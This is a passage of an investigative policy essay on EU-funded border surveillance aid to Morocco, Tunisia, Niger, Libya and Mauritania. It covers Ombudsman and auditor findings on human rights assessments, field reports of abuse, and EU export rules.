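Each project under the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa begins with an action document, a short description of aims, costs and risks that donors use to decide how to vote. The fund's *Border Management Programme for the Maghreb region (BMP-Maghreb)* (2023) is the published action document for a €55 million project in Morocco and Tunisia.

Italy's interior ministry was to help Tunisia's maritime National Guard build a coastal surveillance network. The plan was to connect existing radar stations, build new ones, add daytime and thermal sensors to help operators "discover, classify, recognize and identify targets", and provide three years of maintenance. Morocco was to receive vehicles, aerial surveillance equipment and a biometric system. Mobile units near the borders would have a direct link to a central unit, and the system would draw on existing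 national databases. The recipients included the national police and the DGST, the domestic intelligence service.

The drafters listed six risks: instability in the region, a lack of political will, late deliveries, a change of government in Tunisia, overstretched Tunisian agencies, and tension on the Morocco-Algeria border. All six are risks to the project, not to the people whom the radar would track or whose biometric data the police would store. If Tunisia's government changed, which the drafters considered unlikely, the project team would ask to meet the new leaders and explain the programme.

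Elsewhere, the document does promise human rights training for the people who would operate the equipment, "to prevent potential misuse". But the drafters didn't estimate how likely misuse was or plan for the possibility that training would fail.

A group of Commission staff reviews each draft for quality and then sends it to the operational committee. In July 2018 donors approved the Maghreb project as part of a package of three projects worth €90.5 million, according to Libya Business News' *€90.5m from EU to Strengthen Border Management* (2018). The Commission signed the first contract in August. The implementers were the Italian ministry and the International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental body.

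The action document foresaw no financing agreement with Morocco or Tunisia. According to the European Court of Auditors, the general terms of such agreements let the EU suspend a project if it formally identifies a human rights violation. The Commission instead had contracts with the implementers, the Italian government and ICMPD. It could have stopped deliveries through them, but neither African government had signed the terms allowing suspension over human rights violations.

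The auditors followed the Tunisian half of a project that matches the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa's *Border Management Programme for the Maghreb region (BMP-Maghreb)* in its countries, purpose and starting date. By September 2020 the implementer had awarded only 15% of the Tunisian budget, but the Commission added €10 million that year for a system to watch the entire coast. The implementer later realised that it couldn't finish in time and cancelled the tender in 2023, which left €5 million for other equipment. The BMP-Maghreb page now lists the contract at €65 million.

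The fund's manager only has to inform the operational committee about significant changes, such as a budget increase of more than 20%. Adding €10 million to a €55 million project is an 18% increase, which falls below that threshold. The auditors point out that changes to human rights safeguards don't count as significant either.

The auditors also report that officials amended this project's action document after member states commented on its human rights content, and that the amended text no longer mentioned several safeguards. Two of these were cooperation between border agencies and national human rights bodies, and help for border guards in recognising and preventing rights violations. But the version that the fund published in March 2023 still contains both. Either the fund published an earlier draft or the auditors mixed up the versions, and an outsider can't tell which text the committee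 approved.

### The 2022 decision

Six organisations complained to the Ombudsman in October 2021: Privacy International, Access Now, the Border Violence Monitoring Network, Homo Digitalis, the International Federation for Human Rights and Sea-Watch. They objected to Trust Fund projects that created biometric databases or supplied surveillance equipment and training to border forces. In Niger, a project had provided drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby phones, during a crackdown on activists. The groups argued that the EU treaties required a human rights impact assessment before each approval. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, they wanted the Ombudsman to rule that the missing assessments amounted to maladministration.

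Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, reported the outcome in her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, signed on 28 November 2022. Her staff reviewed 20 projects, including the one in Morocco and Tunisia, and found only three action documents that paired a concrete human rights risk with a remedy. One of the three listed misuse of the data the project collected as a risk. Another had a separate section on human rights risks, which O'Reilly thought had helped the drafters to see them.

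Two more documents contained something useful. One called for a full human rights impact assessment, though only after the project's approval, and the other analysed the effects on vulnerable groups in detail. By contrast, another document's only remedy for human rights risks was "assessing human rights risks".

Three out of 20 is a poor result, but it isn't an estimate for the whole fund. The complainants supplied at least seven of the documents and had good reason to choose bad ones. The fund ran 248 programmes, many of which had nothing to do with surveillance.

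O'Reilly based her findings about the approval process on the Commission's own rules, so they don't depend on the sample. Under those rules, action documents were to be "as concise as possible", and one session of the quality review group should normally be enough. The fund's manager could send a document to the operational committee as late as five working days before the vote. O'Reilly doubted that a donor's representative could read the proposal, find out how the recipient country regulates its police and check its data protection law in that time. She also found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

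In letters to one of the complainants in 2019 and 2020, the Commission had also acknowledged that it couldn't require a partner country to adopt EU-standard laws before the country received tools such as database software. It also said that the fund had no mandate to monitor how the country used the tools after a project ended. The Maghreb project was to last 48 months, but a fingerprint database can stay in use for decades, so the EU's oversight would cover only a small part of that time.

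The Commission could suspend funding during a project, but the European Ombudsman noted that suspension comes only after a violation and seems not to work for transfers of technology or skills. For example, withholding the next instalment for a training centre doesn't take back what police officers have already learned there.

The Commission argued that no law required an impact assessment, since neither the EU's Financial Regulation nor its guidelines on trust funds mention one. O'Reilly relied on a principle of good administration, that officials must inform themselves properly before they decide, without ruling that the law required an assessment. She did not find maladministration and closed the case with one suggestion, that for future trust fund projects the Commission should set out the possible effects on human rights, with remedies, in a separate document or a distinct section of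 the action document.

### Frontex and the civilian missions

The same six groups then complained about two other EU bodies, and O'Reilly opened inquiries into both on 5 October 2022 (Privacy International, *EU Ombudsman opens inquiries into FRONTEX and EEAS*, 2022). Frontex, the EU's border agency, trains foreign border guards and helps African countries run "risk analysis cells", where local analysts collect data on illegal crossings and smuggling. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, runs civilian missions that advise and train police abroad, including one in Niger.

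Frontex had more of a procedure than the Trust Fund. Its Fundamental Rights Officer, an official inside the agency, assesses its work with non-EU countries. European Ombudsman O'Reilly concluded in her *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed*, dated 8 December 2023, that the officer's reviews were an acceptable substitute for a separate impact assessment. The reviews described the human rights situation in the country, considered the possible consequences of cooperation and recommended safeguards.

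Her reservations were about scope and secrecy. Frontex had no criteria for when to consult the officer about one-off activities. The officer hadn't assessed the risk analysis cells until Frontex asked for an assessment in November 2022, a month after the inquiry began. The timing suggests the complaint had some effect, although Frontex might have been planning the request anyway.

Frontex also classified both the procedure and its reply to the Ombudsman, so she couldn't show the reply to the groups that had complained. The groups had described a Frontex course that taught Libyan coastal officers, among other things, how to secure evidence from electronic devices. They said the risk assessment for this course didn't consider that it might facilitate abuse. The public can't check that claim against what the officer wrote, and has to trust the Ombudsman's judgement that the assessments were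 generally sound.

The decision also deals with whose risk an assessment should measure. Frontex's procedure aimed to identify the risk "of Frontex becoming involved" in violations, but O'Reilly said an assessment must start with the people who might suffer. The results can differ because Frontex might face little legal risk from a short course, even if the officers who attend it later search migrants' phones without a legal basis.

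The European Ombudsman had reached a similar conclusion about the civilian missions a few weeks earlier. Her case summary, *How the European External Action Service (EEAS) assesses the potential human rights risk*, accepts the due diligence process in the EEAS's guidelines as an alternative to an impact assessment, provided that the process uses a similar method. The guidelines were probably the EEAS's *Civilian Operations Commander Operational Guidelines on Human Rights Mainstreaming* (2021).

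| Body and date of decision | Checks it already had | Ombudsman's finding | Main suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, for the Trust Fund, November 2022 | Action document, quality review, committee vote | Not sufficient to assess the impact on human rights properly | A separate assessment with remedies for every project |
| EEAS civilian missions, November 2023 | Due diligence guidelines | Acceptable if the method resembles an impact assessment; several shortcomings | Assess every stage; describe how missions identify risks; add data protection rules for sharing information |
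| Frontex, December 2023 | Assessments by its Fundamental Rights Officer | Acceptable in substance; confidential, and needs updating | Publish the procedure; set criteria for one-off activities; always assess surveillance transfers to countries with poor records |

The body that spent billions of euros also had the weakest checks. But O'Reilly judged the EEAS mainly on its guidelines, and good guidelines don't show whether a mission chief in the Sahel follows them.

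### What the auditors added

Like the Ombudsman before it, the European Court of Auditors read files. It also visited Ethiopia, The Gambia, Mauritania, Libya and Tunisia, examined 16 projects, and sent a confidential survey to 176 staff in EU delegations (the EU's embassies), 91 of whom replied.

The auditors reached much the same conclusion about the action documents as O'Reilly, using a different sample. Only five documents in the sample raised any human rights risk. Five documents covered the most dangerous kind of work, border management or security in very unstable areas, and two of these mentioned no human rights risk. The risk sections for security projects looked no different from those for job creation. For eight of the 16 projects, the auditors found no evidence that the quality review had taken place.

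The auditors also looked at what happened after approval, where the Ombudsman had found little to examine. Of 58 reports that Commission staff wrote after visiting projects, only one recorded a check on whether the project was doing harm. External reviewers had done better since 2020. They found no human rights problem in 121 of 130 projects (93%). This counts in the Commission's favour, but most Trust Fund projects carried little risk of abuse, so the overall figure is weak evidence about the border projects.

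Allegations of abuse seem to have got lost. Ten officers in the auditors' survey said they had reported allegations of human rights violations to colleagues, but the Commission's headquarters had a record of only one. Several officers may have reported the same incident, so nine cases did not necessarily go missing. But almost three quarters of respondents had received no guidance on how to pass on an allegation, and there was no common register.

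The Commission told the auditors that it would suspend support if it found a direct link between EU spending and an alleged violation. Although allegations existed, it couldn't show them any formal assessment of such a link. It also described situations in which it would suspend certain activities in Libya. The auditors found clear indications that one of these situations had occurred, but the Commission hadn't suspended any activities. One contract in the sample made the delivery of equipment conditional on respect for human rights, but the Commission had added this clause partway through the contract, and it didn't apply to equipment already delivered.

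Libya was the only country where the Commission hired an outside firm to monitor human rights around the fund's projects. The firm wrote 27 monthly reports between September 2020 and December 2022, and then nine months passed before a second contract began. The auditors thought the reports were useful, but nobody was responsible for following them up. Some Commission staff didn't know where the EU's projects in Libya were, so they couldn't tell whether a reported incident had happened near one.

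### The Commission's defence

The Commission's main argument to the Ombudsman was that governments in the partner countries are chiefly responsible for respecting human rights there. The complainants replied that the EU shares that responsibility when it supplies the means of abuse. Two years later, in its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) instead placed responsibility on the implementing partners.

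Both positions have some merit. A Tunisian coastguard officer answers to Tunisian law, and an implementer on site can see more than an official in Brussels. But an implementer leaves when its contract ends, and the complaint was made because many of the recipient governments had poor human rights records. The Ombudsman's answer was narrower than the complainants'. She asked whether the Commission had found out enough about the risk before it paid, a task that can't fall to anyone else, and she didn't decide who would be to blame for an abuse.

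The Commission also argues that the equipment does good. It told the auditors that its cooperation in Libya aims to save lives at sea, relieve the suffering of migrants and break the business of smugglers, and that suspending aid was unlikely to improve the situation there. This is a serious argument, because somebody has to detect boats in distress, and people could drown if the EU stopped helping the only coastguard nearby.

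Radar finds a boat in the same way for a rescue as for an interception, and the difference lies in where the crew takes the passengers. The European Court of Auditors found that none of the three border projects in its sample had an indicator for how many people the authorities had rescued or intercepted. Neither the Commission nor its critics can therefore use the fund's figures to show whether the equipment saved lives. In its reply, the Commission proposed to measure the effect of its Libyan border projects by counting arrivals in Italy. A fall in arrivals would show that fewer people had crossed, but not whether those who hadn't crossed were safe.

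The best argument for the civil registries is that they give a legal identity to people who struggle to prove who they are without papers. The complainants accept part of this. Privacy International's *The EU, the Externalisation of Migration Control, and ID Systems* urges African states to give all migrants proof of legal identity. The group objects to the biometric database behind the papers, which it believes the EU funds partly to make deportation easier. To deport someone without documents, a European government has to establish the person's nationality, and a national fingerprint register can do that. Niger's 2015 anti-trafficking law, passed at the EU's request, requires the authorities to verify a supposedly Nigerien travel document when a foreign state asks.

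Both purposes can be genuine, and the same record serves both. Privacy International cites Afghanistan as an extreme example of data being used for a new purpose. According to several reports, the Taliban have used biometric databases built under the previous government and its allies to track down people who had worked with American forces. An impact assessment, though it wouldn't have predicted the fall of Kabul, might have examined how much data they needed to hold.

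The Ombudsman's answer applies to both rescue equipment and registries. She wrote that she was examining only whether the Commission had fully assessed the risks, not whether the EU should have transferred the technology. A prior assessment doesn't have to end in a refusal. For the Moroccan biometric system, it could have led donors to ask whether the intelligence service needed access.

### After the suggestions

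O'Reilly's suggestion came too late for the Trust Fund, which had signed its last operational contracts eleven months earlier. She also worded it for "EU Trust Fund projects", so, read literally, it didn't cover NDICI, which isn't a trust fund and was already providing new border money. The Commission replied in April 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Follow-up reply from the European Commission on how it assessed human rights* (2023).

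The Maghreb project continued. ICMPD's *BMP Maghreb* page lists a third phase, funded with NDICI money, that runs until December 2028, ten years after the first contract.

The auditors' report had a better chance of changing practice because it addressed all future development aid. It recommended that the European Commission assess the level of human rights risk when it designs a project, turn safeguards into specific activities, write down a procedure for handling allegations, and record its reasons for continuing or suspending support. The Commission accepted all the recommendations, with a deadline at the end of 2025, and the Council of the European Union, which represents member states, welcomed this. But the Commission also said its risk procedures were already "robust" and promised mainly more guidance and training. It isn't clear whether it met the deadline.

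The European External Action Service (EEAS) has acted more visibly. In October 2023, a month before O'Reilly's decision, it issued the *European Union's human rights and international humanitarian law due diligence policy* (2023) on support to foreign security forces. The European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management (2023) reports that the policy covers all the EU's civilian and military missions, as well as the fund that pays for EU military aid. The EEAS also undertook to include an analysis of human rights risks in the planning documents of civilian missions in 2024. It could hardly have drafted the policy in response to the decision, but the inquiry had been open for a year by then.

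The Commission has become more open only under pressure. In July 2022 it refused an applicant all six documents it had identified about human rights monitoring in Libya. After the European Ombudsman became involved, the Commission identified 14 documents in October 2023 and released parts of some of them.

A later case concerned the EU's 2023 migration agreement with Tunisia. The Commission repeatedly maintained that the agreement needed no prior human rights impact assessment. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had completed a risk exercise for Tunisia before the signing, with criteria much like those of an impact assessment, and had not disclosed it. The Commission can therefore assess a country's human rights record in advance. The risks it had identified were extensive enough for the Ombudsman to suggest that it define concrete criteria for suspending the money. The auditors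 made nearly the same point about Libya.

### Good paperwork and bad outcomes

After the 2022 decision, one of the groups' representatives told Computer Weekly that "just some revised templates" couldn't ensure accountability. The auditors' findings support that view. Five action documents in their sample included measures against harm, but these didn't always lead to any project activity. Under one Libyan border project, Italian officers were supposed to monitor how the Libyans used the equipment, but the auditors found too little evidence that they did.

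Of the ten projects whose action documents had no specific measures against harm, six took precautions anyway, for example by consulting tribal chiefs or mapping water and land with local communities. Experienced implementers may know what to do without instructions from Brussels. A count of deficient documents is therefore evidence that officials approved projects without informing themselves, but it doesn't show how many projects hurt people, and neither O'Reilly nor the auditors presented it that way.

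Neither institution investigated individual abuses. The Ombudsman's staff worked from documents and did not verify the reports of beatings or illegal wiretaps that led to the complaint. The European Court of Auditors tried to visit the Libyan detention centres that the fund had supported, but the Libyan authorities wouldn't let its auditors into any of them and couldn't say who now ran the buildings of those that had closed. Finding out what police and border guards in Niger, Libya and Mauritania did with the equipment would require speaking to the people they stopped, watched or detained.

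## What field reports show once the equipment is handed over

Journalists, rights groups and UN experts have interviewed many of the people whom EU-supported border forces stopped or expelled. Their reports contain three different claims, which critics of the aid often merge. The first is that a police force that received support beat people or detained them illegally. The second is that officers used donated equipment, such as a vehicle, drone or database, to commit the abuse. The third is that an agency took a tool meant for border control or fighting crime and used it against citizens, such as journalists, protesters or opponents.

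Victims' testimony can prove that an agency abused people. To tie a device to the abuse, an investigator also needs evidence that identifies it, such as a log, a serial number or a photograph. To prove that the device was repurposed, the investigator must know what use the donor and recipient had agreed on. Whether the equipment played a part in the abuse matters for policy too. If coastguards beat passengers on deck, a licence condition on their radar won't protect the passengers, and the donor has to decide whether to support that coastguard at all.

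### Niger before and after the coup

In Niger, the EU Trust Fund for Africa set aside €11.5 million for surveillance drones, cameras and software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher. An IMSI catcher imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, which lets the operator identify them. Police often use such devices to track protesters, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation.

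The list comes from Privacy International's *Borders Without Borders*, which draws on EU documents the group spent a year requesting. Niger received the equipment during a crackdown on activists, and its surveillance law lacked basic safeguards. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) reported that twelve European and African groups then wrote to the European Commission, saying the EU had no effective controls to keep its aid from infringing people's rights.

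All this makes misuse plausible, but neither Privacy International nor the Ombudsman's decision identifies an activist whom the authorities tracked with the equipment. Investigators can hardly find one the way they found Cellebrite's victims, because a phone that has connected to a false mast usually keeps no trace that a laboratory could find months later, and the agency that ran a wiretap keeps the record of it.

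In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission did not rule out that a partner country might use the technology for purposes the project hadn't foreseen. It considered the approval procedure and the option of suspending funds sufficient safeguards. The risk register it published for the fund listed no human rights risks as such.

On 26 July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, and the security services that held the equipment came under military rule. On 4 December the junta ended the agreements behind the EU's civilian mission, EUCAP Sahel Niger, and its military partnership mission, according to the EU's security think tank, EUISS (2024). The junta turned to Russia for a defence partnership instead, according to Newsday's *Niger's junta revokes key security agreements with EU*.

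In a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, Wilen (2024) found that the juntas in Mali and Niger took a large amount of equipment from the departing missions or forced them to leave it behind. Wilen considers this a deliberate strategy to supply the juntas' own forces, in some cases for use with new partners such as Russia. The brief covers equipment in general, so it is only indirect evidence about surveillance systems. Niger's junta did not need to seize the Trust Fund's purchases, because the country's authorities already had them.

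Niger's junta may not have gained much from the surveillance equipment handed over to the country. Militarnyi's *Niger Ends Intelligence Cooperation with Russia and Turkey Over Equipment Quality* reports that the junta tried a Moroccan digital intelligence company, then discovered the company's ties to a French firm and ordered the system dismantled. Niger was left with almost no working intelligence systems, and the Presidential Guard resorted to patrolling the capital at night on foot and by motorcycle. This is a single report from a Ukrainian defence news site, but if it is right, the EU-funded wiretapping centre had either stopped working or was no longer much use.

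Repression in Niger still increased after the coup. In allAfrica's *Niger*, published two years later, Jeffrey Smith, director of the pro-democracy think tank Vanguard Africa, said arbitrary detention had become the norm. He also said that human rights had steadily improved under Bazoum. Niger is therefore good evidence that a recipient can become much more dangerous after delivery, but not that the donated equipment contributed to the change.

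### Records in Afghanistan

The strongest reports of reuse by a new regime are those Privacy International cited about the Taliban. The group took over biometric devices and databases in 2021 and reportedly used the records to find people who had worked with American forces, whom it regarded as enemies.

A database also outlasts most other equipment, because a copy of the records is useful for as long as some computer can read it, while a drone needs spare parts and a trained pilot. It is hard to verify whether a database was used in an individual case. A man whom the Taliban find at home can't tell whether they got his name from the biometric database, a payroll list or a neighbour.

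Another American system, PISCES, poses a similar problem under governments that are still in power. The United States has given it to partner countries to screen travellers against watchlists at their borders. A watchlist can include an exiled editor as easily as a wanted bomber. The editor would see only the officer's refusal to let him through, so proof that the system had been used against him would have to come from the list or from someone who maintains it.

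### Phone tools in Morocco

The action document for the EU's border programme for Morocco and Tunisia named Morocco's domestic intelligence service, the DGST, among the recipients. The programme also paid for two phone-extraction tools. Disclose's *How the EU supplied Morocco with phone-hacking spyware* (2022), a joint investigation with the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, traced the purchase through documents from EU institutions. Despite the title, neither tool is spyware.

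The Swedish company MSAB made XRY, which unlocks phones and copies call records, locations and messages, including those on WhatsApp and Signal. The American company Oxygen Forensics made Detective, which can also retrieve data that the phone's owner keeps on Google's, Microsoft's or Apple's servers. A French-Lebanese reseller, Intertech Lebanon, delivered both to the Moroccan police for almost €400,000, less than 1% of the programme's original budget of €55 million. The programme's implementer, ICMPD, supervised the delivery. The EU also paid for training by staff of all three companies.

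A Commission spokesman told the reporters that Morocco had signed a document promising to use the software only against human trafficking. He said the EU was confident Morocco would keep its word, and that doing so was Morocco's "responsibility". The Commission didn't give the reporters a copy. An unpublished promise is of little use to a Moroccan journalist, whose lawyer can't cite it in court. The promise also seems narrower than the programme, which was meant to combat irregular migration as well as trafficking. An officer who searched the phone of a migrant with no link to traffickers would break the promise even though the search served the programme's purpose.

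Disclose found no evidence that either the makers or EU officials had checked how the police used the tools. Intertech's head, Alexandre Taleb, replied that his clients knew what they were buying and that it wasn't his place to judge them. MSAB, Oxygen Forensics, and the Swedish and American export regulators declined to answer, and the Moroccan authorities didn't respond.

The dates matter in judging whether Morocco misused the EU's tools. Disclose opens its report with Abdellatif Hamamouchi, a journalist and activist who says that political police beat him and took his phone in July 2018. The reporters date the EU's help from 2019, so the EU's software can't have opened his phone. His case is evidence of how the police treated critics before the help began, and it should have worried the donors.

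Police arrested the journalist Omar Radi in Casablanca on 5 July 2020 and took his locked iPhone. *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the police opened it with Cellebrite's software, which takes an hour and 45 minutes, and released him after 24 hours. Radi was later sentenced to six years in prison for "espionage" and "rape", and was pardoned in 2024. This is a clear case of police using an extraction tool on a critic, but it involved neither of the products that Disclose traced to the EU.

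The EU may still have played a part through training. According to Scoop's *EU Facilitates Surveillance*, which carries Access Now and Privacy International's demand for an investigation, Moroccan security officials learned to extract phone data with both XRY and Cellebrite's UFED. If the officers who opened Radi's phone attended such a course, the EU would have helped teach them how to extract the data, without supplying the tool. Only the list of participants could show whether they attended.

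The DGST had stronger tools than the EU's software. A former agent, whom the reporters call Safir, said the service bought about 50 new Samsung phones, infected them with spyware and passed them to shops in the Rif region, which sold them to protesters. The DGST began using Pegasus in late 2017, though Morocco has always denied using it. The EU's software probably added little to the DGST's abilities, but it may have mattered more to the ordinary police, who had no access to Pegasus, according to Safir.

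### Spanish training

Training leaves even less of a record than software. Spain's Guardia Civil, a police force with military status, began cooperating with Morocco's DGST in 2014. *Moroccan intelligence is believed to have spied on Spanish agents* (Bautista and Mansouri, 2026) describes training in tracking, infiltration and infecting phones and internet cafés with spyware. Spain wanted information about jihadists in return, and a Guardia Civil source spoke of a "strategic need to maintain a good relationship with the DGST".

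Amnesty International's Security Lab confirmed that the reporters' leaked photographs and documents were authentic. Safir identified two DGST officers in the photographs and said they had taken part in spying on Radi. The photographs are good evidence that they trained with the Guardia Civil, but only Safir's account supports the claim that they used Spanish methods against critics. They might have learned to hide a camera long before the training.

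Safir also recalled that the Spanish officers were shocked to learn that the DGST needed no authorisation to spy on someone. If so, the trainers knew that no court would control how their students used the lessons. Safir said the trainers also became targets, because the DGST had access to their communications while they taught in Morocco. Spain's interior and defence ministries didn't answer the reporters' questions.

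### Mauritania opened its doors

Abuse by the recipient agencies is best documented in Mauritania. Human Rights Watch recorded scores of violations against men, women and children by the country's security forces between 2020 and early 2025. The violations included torture and rape, and the forces responsible included the police, coastguard, navy, gendarmerie and army, according to allAfrica's *Mauritania*. Human Rights Watch concluded that EU and Spanish support for Mauritania's border authorities had made the abuse worse.

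The EU and Spain signed a €210 million migration agreement with Mauritania in March 2024, so it can't explain the earlier abuses. Human Rights Watch argues that they had been outsourcing migration control to the country long before then, despite continuing violations. Donors can point to a 46% fall in arrivals in Europe by the West African route between January and July 2025, compared with the same months of 2024, according to Frontex figures cited in Newswav's *EU's and Spanish migration policies ‘exacerbate’ rights abuses in Mauritania*.

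Some of that fall may reflect raids on land. The Mauritanian Association of Human Rights counted 1,200 deportations in March 2025 alone, according to Alarme Phone Sahara, a network that helps migrants in the region. Witnesses told the network that police threw people to the floor, beat and handcuffed them, and loaded them onto pickups. Many were stranded at Rosso, on the Senegalese side of the border, or at Gogui in Mali. They included cleaners, builders and plumbers who lived and worked in Mauritania.

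The UN special rapporteur on the human rights of migrants, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, saw some of this system when he visited Mauritania from 2 to 12 September 2025. In *Preliminary findings and observations of the United Nations Special Rapporteur*, Madi (2025) thanked the government for its openness during the visit. He went to detention centres in two cities and watched three emergency landings of more than 300 rescued migrants, according to JURIST's *UN expert praises Mauritania legal reforms but raises concern over migrant rights*. He praised the authorities' quick response to the landings.

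Madi's full report on Mauritania was harsher. *Externalisation of Migration Governance and the Human Rights of Migrants* (Pulinets, 2026), an account of the June 2026 Human Rights Council debate for the Geneva group GICJ, summarises its main concerns. Madi described mass expulsions without an assessment of each person's case, arbitrary detention and the confiscation of papers issued by the UN refugee agency. He also found that the law had moved towards security and enforcement, partly under pressure from European partners. But he acknowledged that Mauritania hosts hundreds of thousands of displaced people, most of them from Mali.

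Less than three months after that debate, Africa Intelligence's *EU to supply Nouakchott with German and Portuguese drones* (2026) reported that Mauritania's defence and security forces would receive two batches of drones worth €6 million. The programme covers both border surveillance and search and rescue. Madi's observations support the case for rescue, since a drone that finds a drifting boat sooner could save the people on board, but they also show what may happen to those people on shore. Donors could ask Mauritania to record, for every boat that a drone finds, how many passengers the police later detained or expelled. Otherwise, the drones will lead to the same dispute as the Tunisian radar.

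### Libya and Tunisia

Libya's border project supplied patrol boats, SUVs, workstations and radio-satellite equipment to the coastguard authorities and the Directorate for Combatting Illegal Migration. Privacy International cites evidence that Libyan authorities beat migrants on board vessels, and reports of rape and torture in the camps where the migrants were then held. If the crew beat people on a donated boat, a photograph of the hull number might prove that donated equipment was involved. The workstations and radios could have helped the crew find the migrants, but nobody on deck would have seen that equipment in use.

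Frontex's training plan for Libyan coastal officers included taking fingerprints from "children and people with vulnerabilities". A register of those fingerprints would deserve as much attention as the boats, because the authorities could use it long after a passenger had left the camp.

In October 2026 the EU signed a further €25 million for border management, search and rescue, and action against smugglers in eastern Libya, according to a letter from the Commission's president that the medical charity MSF cites. MSF wants the support to stop, and notes that the Commission accepts that migrants' safety can't be guaranteed in Libya. It also says EU money reaches the same actors who threaten civilian rescuers. MSF works with people rescued in the Mediterranean, so it has both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the dispute. A rival to the Tripoli administration controls the east, so assurances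 the EU obtained from Tripoli may carry little weight there.

Tunisia signed an agreement with the EU in 2023. In *Libya* (2026), a joint statement to the Human Rights Council, the International Commission of Jurists and Human Rights Watch accuse the Tunisian authorities of having since subjected Black African migrants to arbitrary detention, sexual violence and collective expulsion. The authorities have also prosecuted and detained members of associations that help migrants or fight racism. These are abuses against people who live in the country and criticise its policy, but detaining activists does not require coastal radar. The Trust Fund's planned system to watch the entire Tunisian coast is especially unlikely to have contributed, because the implementer cancelled the tender in 2023.

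### Vehicles are easier to trace than software

The best evidence that a force used donated equipment in an abuse concerns vehicles. In May 2024, a group of international media outlets reported that security forces in Morocco, Mauritania and Tunisia had rounded up Black people from sub-Saharan countries, including some legal residents, and left them in the desert. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the journalists used public tenders and visual analysis to match vehicles in images of the round-ups and expulsions to vehicles that European countries had provided.

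The method works for vehicles because one seen on the road can be matched by sight to one described in a tender, but surveillance AI can't be identified this way. If the police had used a donated database to choose which houses to raid, the people inside would have seen only the trucks. The lack of similar proof for drones and biometric systems is therefore weak evidence that they played no part.

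The clearest report of EU border aid being reused against citizens concerns a whole police unit. A €74 million Trust Fund project for the Sahel created, equipped and trained a special unit in Senegal to fight crime near the border with Mali. The foundation notes that Al Jazeera reported in February 2024 that the government had used the unit to violently suppress protests. The project was probably GAR-SI, which set up gendarmerie units in five Sahelian countries. Privacy International's *Europe’s Shady Funds to Border Forces in the Sahel* suggests that such a unit's equipment might include drones, night vision and cameras.

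In Senegal, the government only had to give the unit new orders, and the unit took its training and equipment with it. Because no device had to change hands, a ban on transferring equipment to another agency would have made no difference, though donors might consider such a ban a strong safeguard.

The cases therefore support different claims. "None" in the table means that the reports discussed here identify no case.

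| Case | Abuse by the recipient's forces | Abuse using the donated equipment | Reuse against citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, surveillance equipment | Crackdown at the time of delivery; arbitrary detention since the coup | None | None |
| Morocco, phone-extraction tools | Seizure of critics' phones | None | None with the EU-bought tools |
| Mauritania, border forces | Well documented from 2020 to 2025 | None for surveillance equipment | None |
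| Morocco, Mauritania and Tunisia, desert expulsions | Documented | Documented for vehicles | The victims were migrants |
| Libya, boats and communications | Documented at sea and in camps | Plausible for boats | None |
| Senegal, border unit | Reported | The unit itself, with its training | Reported, against protesters |
| Afghanistan, biometric databases | Reported | Reported | Reported, by a new regime |

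### What the special rapporteur concluded

Madi (2026), in *Externalization of migration governance*, examined border externalisation worldwide, distinguishing between measures that prevent people from arriving, the processing of asylum claims in other countries, and removal to third states. He added three risks to his earlier findings: forced labour, family separation and the growing use of digital surveillance.

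Computer Weekly's *Digital surveillance tech facilitates ‘arbitrary’ border abuses* summarises what Madi wrote about the technology. States that outsource border control increasingly supply biometric systems, drones and monitoring tools, which help the recipients track and intercept migrants. Drone use can undermine a person's right to leave a country or contribute to refoulement, the forcible return or rejection of migrants. Border databases can violate the right to privacy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Madi also linked the technology to racial profiling, and noted that the UN itself helps run biometric systems in refugee camps in Kenya and Bangladesh.

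These findings mainly cover what the tools make possible and which rights are at stake. They don't establish how often a border force has used a donated drone to push people back. The Mauritanian visit is a better model for investigating that, since Madi could inspect the places where the authorities held people. But a special rapporteur needs the government's agreement for an official visit, and governments have less reason to agree when they have more to hide.

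The EU and Italy told the Human Rights Council that cooperation agreements are consistent with their legal obligations if they include appropriate safeguards. Madi went further and called for ways to suspend the use of a technology when nobody can effectively reduce the risk to people's rights. A donor could perhaps stop paying for a phone-extraction software licence, but it can't recall a fingerprint database from a government that already owns it. The Trust Fund had no mandate even to check on such a database after a project ended. A donor that wants the power to inspect a technology and suspend its use would therefore have to write both into the agreement before delivery.

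Outsiders have had little chance to inspect the equipment or its use in most of these countries. Libya kept the EU's auditors out of its detention centres, and the Commission withheld Morocco's promise about the phone tools. In Niger, Privacy International couldn't learn what equipment an EU-supported border unit at Birni n'Konni was due to receive, although the EU's partners planned to supply and supervise the unit for three years. Sometimes even the donor didn't know what equipment it was funding. An €11 million EU aid project for Jordan in 2018 included equipment for "specialised investigation techniques", but the agreement left the choice of equipment until after the EU had approved the money.

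## What the rules of democracies require of use abroad

Donors have to negotiate the power to inspect or suspend a surveillance system because export law barely provides it. Much of the relevant law is European, and most EU member states have at least one surveillance technology company, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, which governs the export of products with both civilian and military uses. It has applied directly in every member state since 9 September 2021. It binds exporters, who must apply for licences, and the national offices that decide on them. It places no duties on a foreign police force beyond any promise the force signs.

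### What counts as surveillance

Annex I of the Regulation lists products that need an export licence. Its surveillance entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 governments agree on weapons and dual-use items to control. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Israel takes part.

The list of controlled technologies has grown after scandals. Gaddafi's use of interception equipment prompted controls on such equipment in 2012, and a 2013 update added intrusion software and network surveillance systems.

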